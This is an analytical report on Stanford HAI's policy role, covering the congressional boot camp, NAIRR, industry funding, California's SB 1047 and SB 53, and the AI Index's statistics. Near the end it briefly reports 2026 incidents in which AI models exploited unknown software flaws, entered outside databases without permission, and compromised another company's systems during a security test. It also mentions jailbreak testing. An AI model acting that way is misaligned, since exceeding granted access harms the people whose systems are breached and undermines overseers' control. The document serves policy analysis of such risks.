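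There seems to be no public evidence that the boot camp has changed a vote or a bill. Attendance from both parties has been steady, and Stanford HAI (2023) quoted a satisfied participant and listed alumni who had moved to other government posts. But people who apply for an AI course tend to work on AI already, so a bill from an alumnus's office is weak evidence that the camp had an effect. For example, the 2026 list includes an aide to Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose draft of a national AI law is dated June, two months before the camp. If HAI has more good applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare what those admitted and those turned away did.

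The camp also has more competition now. In 2022 congressional staff reported 24 privately paid trips about AI, which is also the number of staffers who attended the boot camp. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counted 89 trips already reported for 2024, before that year's camp. Johns Hopkins and Princeton have started similar courses, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024). This makes it even harder to tell what any staffer learned from HAI in particular.

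### From a research cloud to a national program

HAI's influence is easier to trace in the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. In early 2020 Li and John Etchemendy called for a "national research cloud," a government-funded supply of computing power and public data for academics. Like CRFM's founders a year later, they argued that universities could no longer afford the research that companies were doing.

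The idea then moved through government in several steps:

1. A law that took effect in January 2021 created a federal task force to plan the resource. Li was a member. Russell Wald, now HAI's executive director, co-wrote a separate Stanford plan, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021).
2. In January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.
3. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot, which it did in January 2024. Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft took part.
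4. The pilot supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, Government Executive (2026) reported.
5. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up and run an operations center, according to Bruch (2026).

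The operations center coordinates the organizations that supply computing power and data, and trains the researchers who use them. Its budget is $7 million a year, while the task force wanted an average of about $430 million a year for the whole resource. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the center's budget covers coordination and much of the computing comes from partners. But a program that depends on contributions is less secure than one with its own budget, because the partners can decide how much to give.

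A Senate bill, S. 4441, would establish NAIRR in law within NSF, according to Congress Docket. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, also has a section on NAIRR.

HAI probably made NAIRR happen sooner and gave it some of its shape, but someone else would very likely have persuaded the government to pay for academic computing even without HAI. Li and Etchemendy were early and prominent advocates, and Li helped write the federal plan. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, recommended much the same thing at around the same time. By 2023 HAI was holding public discussions of NAIRR with people from other policy groups, such as the Center for Data Innovation and SeedAI. Universities across the country and companies that sell chips and cloud services also stood to gain from the program. The Trump administration later included the operations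 center in its AI plan.

NAIRR is also only partly a safety measure. Public computing would help academics run large tests like HELM's, but they could equally use it to make models more capable.

### What HAI has asked for on safety

Most of HAI's recent proposals on safety would give people outside the companies more information. Three briefs from 2025 are good examples:

- In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen and colleagues recommended checking companies' claims against their tests.
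- In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Kevin Klyman and others asked for a legal "safe harbor" for outsiders who test models in good faith. Without one, a researcher who gets a chatbot to break its rules may lose her account or face a lawsuit.
- In *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, Daniel Ho and two co-authors proposed that the government collect reports of harm from AI systems in use, as it already does for medicines.

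These measures would complement each other. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a drug. A reporting system could reveal that this had happened to 40 patients in different hospitals, each of which thought its case was a fluke. Independent researchers could then find out what triggers the mistake, and regulators could compare the results with the developer's claims. But none of the three proposals would by itself stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. They make most sense if there is time to learn from early failures, and there may not be for the worst risks.

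HAI's leaders have concentrated on research funding. In their welcome note to the 2026 boot camp, Li, Wald and James Landay argued that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. They called for acting quickly but thoughtfully, and did not propose any particular safety rule. But HAI has also been discussing stronger measures. In September 2026 it published a conversation in which Reich and two other Stanford scholars considered independent evaluation, self-improving AI and whether a "kill switch" could make advanced AI safer.

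HAI's caution is partly deliberate. In HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), Etchemendy wrote that the institute made "no pretense of having answers" to many of the policy questions AI raises, and described its role as supporting research and bringing people together to debate it. HAI did contribute to a 2025 report for California on frontier AI policy, which was more directly connected to legislation.

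### Company money and company ties

HAI offers companies four levels of membership. At the upper three, part of the fee goes into what HAI calls a "wallet," which the company can direct toward research.

| Level | Fee per year | Wallet per year |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | $5 million, for three years | $1.155 million for research and activities that fit the member's priorities |
| Strategic | $1 million | $550,000 for projects that fit the member's priorities |
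| Impact | $350,000 | $200,000 for broader research themes |
| Ecosystem | $75,000 | None |

The founding terms come from Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), a brochure in which managers at Google, IBM and Wells Fargo praise the industry programs. The other three levels are in HAI's *Industry*. Accenture, SAP and PwC have also joined. HAI's industry programs brought in at least $12.8 million in 2024–25.

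Etchemendy answered worries about this money by saying that HAI raises funds from five sources (federal grants, foundations, individuals, corporate gifts and corporate research grants) so that it does not depend on any one. He also wrote, "No outside entities set our research agenda or determine its outcome or dissemination." HAI's fundraising policy rules out donations that might compromise the independence of its work. Under the membership rules, companies get no exclusive access to results, and the program intends to release its software as open source.

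As at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, these rules protect the results of research better than they protect the choice of questions. HAI tells companies that Strategic members "help shape the problems" its researchers work on, which is hard to reconcile with Etchemendy's statement.

Wald said in 2023 that his policy division took no corporate money, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for most of that year's boot camp, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a news report. But companies could get access to the policy team without funding it. Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* (2022) offered companies paying $1 million a year "opportunities to engage with" the team. The program's current list of benefits does not include this.

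Many of the people who teach congressional staff have ties to the industry. Li is chief executive of World Labs, an AI company she co-founded. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who was on the 2026 program, chairs the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Philip Wong, who taught the session on chips, advises the chipmaker TSMC as its chief scientist, and Koyejo spends part of his time at Google. HAI disclosed all of these ties in the booklet for staffers. It is hard to find people who understand advanced AI and have never worked with the companies that build it.

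The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued against such ties in 2024, after Representative Ro Khanna invited 22 academics to Congress to bring "some objectivity" to the debate on AI. Its *Working the Refs* found that 15 of them had links to big technology companies that Khanna had not disclosed. Four were from HAI: Li, Reich, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew Ng. Reich cited HAI's fundraising policy in response.

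The group used a very broad definition of a link. It counted Sarah Myers West because the AI Now Institute, which she helps run, started with money from Microsoft and Google, even though the institute later stopped taking such money and became a critic of the industry. The only link it gave for Reich was his position at HAI. Its findings are a good argument for disclosure, but they do not show that money changed anyone's advice. HAI's record is also inconclusive, since CRFM gave Google, one of HAI's partners, only an average transparency score in 2025 but gave IBM, another partner, the highest.

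Industry influence is easier to see in the choice of speakers. The three speakers at the 2026 session on the role of business were the founder of a venture capital firm, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault had also spoken in 2025. That year his firm and OpenAI pledged money to a $100 million political fund to prevent stricter AI rules, according to *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025). The main dinner in 2026 featured Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and was about "U.S.-led innovation." Raji and some of the Stanford scholars could offer a more critical view, but they spoke in other sessions.

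Moore objects that sponsored trips let executives make their case to congressional staff, usually without watchdog groups there to answer them. Under congressional rules, a company that employs lobbyists can normally invite House staff only to a one-day event, with no more than two nights in a hotel. But the House's *Primary Trip Sponsor Form* exempts universities from that limit, so Stanford can host staffers for three days and include executives from those companies on the program. HAI could address much of Moore's objection by adding an industry critic to the session on business.

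## Stanford's part in California's frontier AI law

Stanford scholars have had a more direct effect on AI legislation in California than in Washington. In 2024 Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed a state bill to regulate the most capable AI models. The governor vetoed it and asked her to help lead a group that would advise him on what to do instead. A year later he signed a law based partly on the group's advice.

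### The bill that Li opposed

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Wiener wanted to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for a repeat offense.

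Li set out her objections to the bill in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which no developer can fully predict, though she did not oppose regulation in general. She feared that the shutdown rule would discourage programmers from building on open models, because someone might switch those models off. Universities depend on open models, so she expected academic research to suffer badly. She also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

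Some of this criticism was weaker than it sounded. Wiener had already amended the bill so that the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control. A university lab that retrained an open model would have had no duties unless it spent at least $10 million on the retraining. But a company that released a model's weights would still have been responsible for many of the cheaply altered versions, which could well have made companies less willing to release weights.

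Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that leading developers had already promised to do most of this testing but could easily drop those promises if a competitor got ahead. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Li's company World Labs.

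Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. Two law firms' articles instead emphasize outside pressures. HSF Kramer's *California passes broad safety and transparency law for frontier AI developers* (2025) attributes the veto to a backlash from technology companies, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) attributes it to fears for the state's competitiveness.

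### Who wrote the report

Newsom asked Li to co-lead the working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom wanted guardrails based on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the models and their risks.

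Many of the report's writers were from Stanford. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, was a lead writer with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Percy Liang, Daniel Ho and Anka Reuel also contributed. The report relies heavily on their earlier work, including the index's scores and the idea of marginal risk. Its proposals on outside researchers and incident reports are close to those in HAI's policy briefs.

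The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. Government Technology reported that Congress was then considering a ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending package. The Senate removed the ban two weeks later.

### Lessons from tobacco, oil and the internet

The group looked to the history of other industries for guidance. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Computer scientists had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, the flaws were hard to remove. The group concluded that governments sometimes have only a short time to make a technology safe cheaply.

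The other two main cases are about companies that knew more than they told the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for publicity that stressed doubt. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single line. ExxonMobil's scientists predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. The group drew from these cases the principle "trust but verify," meaning that the state should use companies' expertise but have someone independent check their claims.

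The report also gives more positive examples, such as seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. They save thousands of lives a year without interfering with driving.

Some commenters objected that AI companies publish far more about the dangers of their products than tobacco companies did. The writers answered that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. A bigger weakness is that the danger turned out to be real in all three main examples. Including technologies whose feared dangers never appeared might have led to different lessons. The writers also admit that a state can inspect a building or a car much more easily than software that crosses borders.

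### What the group recommended

The group asked for more public information in five areas: where training data comes from, how developers manage risks, how they protect their models from theft, how they test models before release, and how people use them afterward.

Developers can disclose only what they know, so the group also wanted outsiders to test the models. Thousands of people are willing to do this, and they notice different things; a pharmacist might ask about a drug combination that no tester at the company had considered. But many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of research. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a legal safe harbor, similar to the protection some computer security researchers have. HAI has also proposed this kind of safe harbor, and the group supported the idea. The group also wanted a way to pass findings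 on to other developers, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

Existing whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. If an engineer learns that her company is about to release a model without the safety tests it promised, and breaking that promise is legal, her employer may be free to fire her for reporting it. The group suggested that lawmakers consider also protecting people who report risks in good faith. It left open whether to include contractors, which would bring more problems to light but cost companies more.

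The proposed incident reporting system would require developers to report harm and allow users to do so. The group advised starting with a narrow list of harms, so that reports would not overwhelm officials, and expanding it later. The group acknowledged that companies and doctors often fail to report even when the law requires it.

Finally, lawmakers must decide which developers to regulate. The group compared four kinds of threshold:

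| Threshold based on | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | A small company can build a very influential model |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Says little about how dangerous the model is or how many people use it |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of hacking skills | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of business users | Nobody knows it until after release |

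It advised against general measures of company size and against relying on computing power alone. It described test results and impact as more promising but not yet practical.

### How to act on incomplete evidence

The report divides risks into two groups, following an international scientific review led by Bengio. There is clear evidence of harm from scams, biased answers and sexual images made without consent. The evidence is growing but unclear for large job losses, AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control over AI. Governments that act early on the second group may pass useless rules, but if they wait, they may act too late.

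The group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reports, and using that evidence to decide whether stricter rules are necessary. It did not insist that harm must happen first. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage, and it also accepted simulations and reasoning from past cases as evidence.

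Their revisions show how quickly the evidence can change. Between the draft and the final version, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Bommasani, the three leaders of the working group and others published "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" in *Science* on 31 July 2025. They argued that evidence should shape policy and that policy should in turn speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include more testing before release, disclosure of safety practices and protection for outside researchers. These proposals closely match those in the California report but are addressed to governments in general.

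### What became law

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025 to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster, and he added rules on disclosure and incidents after the report appeared. The working group did not endorse any bill, but Clark Barrett of the Stanford Center for AI Safety called SB 53 "a positive step." Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

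| The group's recommendation | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety and security practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; all covered developers must publish a report with each new model | Included |
| Publish information on training data and on how people use models | No such duty (a separate 2024 law covers training data) | Left out |
| Have independent experts assess risks | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but need not use any | Weakened |
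| Protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits | Nothing | Left out |
| Protect whistleblowers, including those who report risks that break no law | Covers only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks | Weakened |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users report them | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; the public can also report | Included |
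| Do not rely on computing power or company size alone, and keep thresholds up to date | Uses computing power and revenue; the state reviews the definitions every year | Weakened |

The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also lacks SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and larger penalties. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 setting new standards for frontier AI safety disclosures*. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train.

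Some of the changes that weakened the bill came late. In July it still protected contractors and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The final law does not protect contractors, and only the Legislature can change the definitions.

The thresholds are the oddest result, because they combine the two measures the group trusted least. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (piece of text). Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters at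 a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold, so one of the strongest open models of 2025 falls outside the law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to the largest models, but the bill he signed uses the same computing threshold.

On the other hand, SB 53 partly protects the engineer whose company skips its promised tests. Since a large developer must now follow its published framework, she would be reporting a violation of the law. But she gets this protection only if managing such risks is part of her job. The company could also avoid a violation by promising less, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

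### The first year

The state has published little so far about how well the law works. The attorney general's first annual report on whistleblowers and the first yearly review of which developers the law should cover are both due from January 2027, according to LexBlog. From then, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized summary of the incident reports it receives.

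The California Department of Technology is responsible for the review and invited public comments through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page until 1 June 2026. The department can recommend new definitions to the Legislature but cannot adopt them. It also held workshops, for which Rob Reich of HAI and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley wrote a paper recommending how to put the transparency requirements into practice. Stanford HAI published the paper in September.

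Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, but what companies should report about these models is unsettled. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that the summaries cover what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who is in charge. The summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months, including to develop its successor, before the public knows that it exists.

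Events in 2026 moved faster than the reviews. AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes. Cuéllar worked on the report before he joined Anthropic. It calls the law a critical first step but finds that California needs better independent evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that develops its own successors.

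Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify whether AI systems are safe, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The review's proposals came out on 18 November, and Reich was one of four outside experts who advised on them. Under the proposals, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier also included outside testing and shutdown. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations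 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act on the proposals when he takes office in January.

### Too slow, too weak or too burdensome

The researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in 2025 that demands for better evidence can delay regulation for years, particularly when companies control much of it. They also cited tobacco and oil. The working group could fairly reply that it had recommended acting at once to get the evidence, which these critics wanted too. The two groups disagree about what should happen in the meantime. SB 1047 would have required annual audits from January 2026. SB 53 brought disclosure that month instead, and any duty to test independently will come in 2027 at the earliest. It is hard to say whether the audits would have prevented any of the 2026 incidents,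 since SB 1047 was aimed at much larger disasters, but they would have given the state an independent view of how companies were controlling their models.

Others argue that disclosure is too weak a duty. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that nobody has to verify companies' claims, and that a company that finds a catastrophic risk in its own model has no general duty to reduce it. In *California's AI Transparency Law 'Best We Could Hope For' in Current Climate*, Munoz (2025) reports that Hamid Ekbia of Syracuse University objects that the law leaves too much to whistleblowers but doubts that a stronger one could have passed.

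Defenders such as the Reason Foundation, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, reply that timely disclosure gives the state the information it needs while leaving room to experiment. That is a good argument for disclosure as a first step, but a less convincing one for leaving out independent checks, because the working group's own tobacco example was about companies that misled the public about what they knew. A safe harbor for outside researchers would have been an easy way to get some checking, and it is hard to see why the Legislature left it out.

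The opposite complaint is that states should not regulate AI developers at all. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* makes the same objection but praises the law's transparency reports and whistleblower protections. So far the state laws are fairly consistent. New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company that publishes a framework for California should be able to reuse most of it. Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53, supported it.

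The burden could become much heavier under the November proposals, which call for baseline standards for all AI developers instead of only the largest. Li's worry about small companies and universities was a fairly weak objection to a bill with a threshold of $100 million per model, but it would deserve more attention if the new rules had no such minimum. Her point about open models would also be relevant again, since a shutdown order could not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

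## How the AI Index is made and used

HAI also gives lawmakers statistics through its AI Index, a free annual report of more than 400 pages. People had downloaded the 2025 edition 114,497 times by September of that year, according to HAI. The staff collect some of the data themselves and take the rest from companies, research groups and public databases.

### Who writes it and where the numbers come from

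A small team at HAI, led by Sha Sajadieh, writes the report under a steering committee of 18 people. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* lists company affiliations for five of them: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). The report's nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion.

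| Subject | Who collects the data | How |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Lightcast | Gathers job ads from over 51,000 websites and counts those that mention any of more than 300 AI skills |
| Investment | Quid | Searches more than 8 million company profiles for AI firms |
| Company safety practices | McKinsey and the AI Index | Survey business leaders |
| Laws in G20 countries | Digital Policy Alert and the AI Index | A program searches legislative websites, Google's Gemini picks out laws about AI, and staff check the results |
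| US state laws | AI Index | Searches all 50 legislatures' websites for "artificial intelligence" |
| Papers on responsible AI | AI Index | Searches six conferences for keywords and checks ambiguous ones by hand |
| Model test scores | AI Index | Copies them from leaderboards and company announcements, and assumes that companies' figures are accurate |

Tests of AI models use different scales, so the staff express each year's best score as a percentage of the human score. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, people complete about 72% of the tasks and the best model completes 66.3%, or about 92% of the human score.

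On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the best models' scores rose from about 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), gives the same two numbers without mentioning the baseline, so a reader could think that models now solve almost every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, solved about 77% of the problems, according to the report's second chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026).

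### How 362 incidents became a headline

One of the report's 15 main takeaways is that AI incidents are "rising sharply," from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Its sources include journalists and academics, and its editors review each submission to decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The Index staff then chart the number of incidents per year.

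The AI Incident Database covers very different kinds of harm. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update relaxed its filters. The database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, includes an entry about a California police officer who reportedly used a license plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. Each incident counts once, however many people it affects.

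The count rose by 55%, but harm may have risen by much less. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents every year. If people report 23.3% of them one year and 36.2% the next, the count will go from 233 to 362 with no change in harm. People also use AI more each year. If use had doubled between 2024 and 2025, reported incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter with the incident chart, acknowledges that the database favors English-language media and highly visible cases, and that totals for past years keep changing. The list of takeaways omits these warnings, and the heading there also omits the word "documented."

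The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from news in many languages. It recorded an average of 326 a month in the six months to January 2026, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The Index staff still rely mainly on the smaller database because they consider its records more reliable and stable. They point out that both sources show a steep rise. But both depend heavily on the news, so the rise could be due to journalists paying more attention to AI.

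McKinsey surveys companies directly, which provides a partial check. The share that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both years, but among those companies, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

Public counts also miss incidents that companies keep quiet or don't notice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that they had not noticed or disclosed. If the database adds these cases, its total will rise because companies looked for them. The true number of incidents has probably increased as more people use AI, but the count is poor evidence of whether AI systems themselves have become more dangerous.

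### Safety findings in the 2026 edition

The staff checked which results developers had published for seven leading models on nine common tests of capability and nine of safety or responsibility.

| Model | Capability tests with published results | Safety and responsibility tests with published results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
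| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 63 | 36 | 5 |

The editors add that an empty cell does not mean a company ignores safety, since developers run their own tests and rarely publish the results in a form outsiders can compare. A company may also have good reasons to skip some of these tests. One of the nine, the 2021 bias benchmark BBQ, seems to measure reasoning as much as bias. The table is good evidence that outsiders cannot easily compare models on safety, but it doesn't show which models are safe.

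Results also depend on the user's intentions. On AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard, most models were rated "good" or "very good" in normal use. Nearly every model did worse when testers tried to get past its safeguards, though the chapter's summary says all of them did. The published results for this second test identify the models only by number, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model.

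The McKinsey survey suggests that businesses using AI have become more organized about its risks but less confident in how they handle problems:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with no responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Average maturity of their practices, on a scale of 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Companies that made a dedicated AI governance role mainly responsible | 14% | 17% |
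| Companies with incidents that rated their response "excellent" | 28% | 18% |

The survey did not include China. The companies assessed themselves, so a lower rating may mean that they responded worse or that they had learned to judge themselves more strictly. The chapter's highlights wrongly report that AI governance roles "grew 17%." The 17% in the third row is the share of companies in 2025.

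The chapter also reviews research on whether improving one aspect of responsible AI makes another worse. In a 2024 study of programs that classify faces, Kemmerzell and Schreiner used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to prevent individuals in the data from being identified. This improved privacy but reduced fairness and lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points. In a 2025 study, Wasif and colleagues simulated hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patients' scans. Stronger privacy made the model 14.8 points less accurate at recognizing Alzheimer's disease. Missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data, because the noise obscured more of their contribution. Encryption protected privacy with less effect on fairness but took two to three times as much computing power.

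These costs are serious, but the editors overstate the findings in their summary by writing that improving one dimension "consistently degraded others." In the face study, training on more varied images made the programs more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. A third study compared 11 existing language models and found that different models led on different measures, which does not show that making a model safer would make it less accurate. The editors do acknowledge that the studies cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose AI.

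### Capability and the gap with China

The report describes rapid but uneven progress. The best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3% in a year, and leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions designed to be hard for AI. But the best model read analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, and robots succeeded at 12% of household tasks.

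The most widely quoted finding is that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed." It comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Under the usual chess formula, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

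1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

People would therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 85%.

The report also gives the lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage means little, because the zero point of Arena's ratings is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the votes and the 39-point gap would stay the same, but the lead would become 8.4%. The editors do not mention this problem, but they cite research suggesting that companies can raise their Arena ratings by adapting models to the site.

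Other measures gave different results later in the year, and the figures do not form a single series. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, which it called a record low, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, "the lowest on record," although the AI Index had already reported 2.7% for March.

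By late November, commentators were discussing whether the gap would widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Anthropic has also released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.6 since March. Anyone who quotes the April report in December is therefore comparing older models.

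Its figures on reliability have aged too. The report gives hallucination rates for 26 models on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rates ranged from 22% to 94%. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, but 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

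### Who uses the index

News organizations often use the AI Index, especially in stories about China. Fortune (2026) and Caixin Global (2026) both reported the narrowing gap within days of the report's release. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) covered the subject again in September, and HAI lists it among the stories that cite the index. *The Hill* used the report to cover how much more optimistic experts are than the public. For example, 73% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public.

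Figures can change as people repeat them. In the report, the top models of four companies were within 25 Arena points of each other. A summary by the United Nations University put six companies in that range, adding Alibaba and DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader.

The index's effect on government is harder to trace. Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the project's home page, mentions "high-level policymakers" in the United States, Britain and the European Union but names no law that relies on the index. Nestor Maslej, who edited the index before Sajadieh, also co-wrote a 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, a major official report led by Yoshua Bengio. The index probably influences policy mainly by giving officials and journalists a common set of facts, which makes errors in its summaries more serious.

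### Changing methods, country rankings and sponsors

The report depends on data that its staff cannot fully check. They assume that companies' test scores are accurate but warn that independent testers sometimes get lower ones. Sources can also stop being updated. The 2026 edition has charts from HELM Safety and HELM Arabic, and CRFM has since stopped adding evaluations to HELM.

Changes in method make it risky to compare editions. Suppose the US government awarded a $100 million software contract in 2019 and added $5 million of AI work in 2025. Under the old method, the staff could count the whole contract as AI spending. They now count only the first AI-related payment and those after it. This is more sensible, and they report that it preserves the trends, but it lowers their estimates of total spending, particularly for the early years. A reader who compared one year's figure from an old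 edition with the next year's from the new one could wrongly conclude that spending fell.

The same problem affects some safety measures. On a test of how often models add false information to summaries, the leading models had error rates of 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 edition and 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. The editors note that the two editions cover different models, so the figures do not show that any model got worse. The report also repeats the fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, although most of that index's questions had changed.

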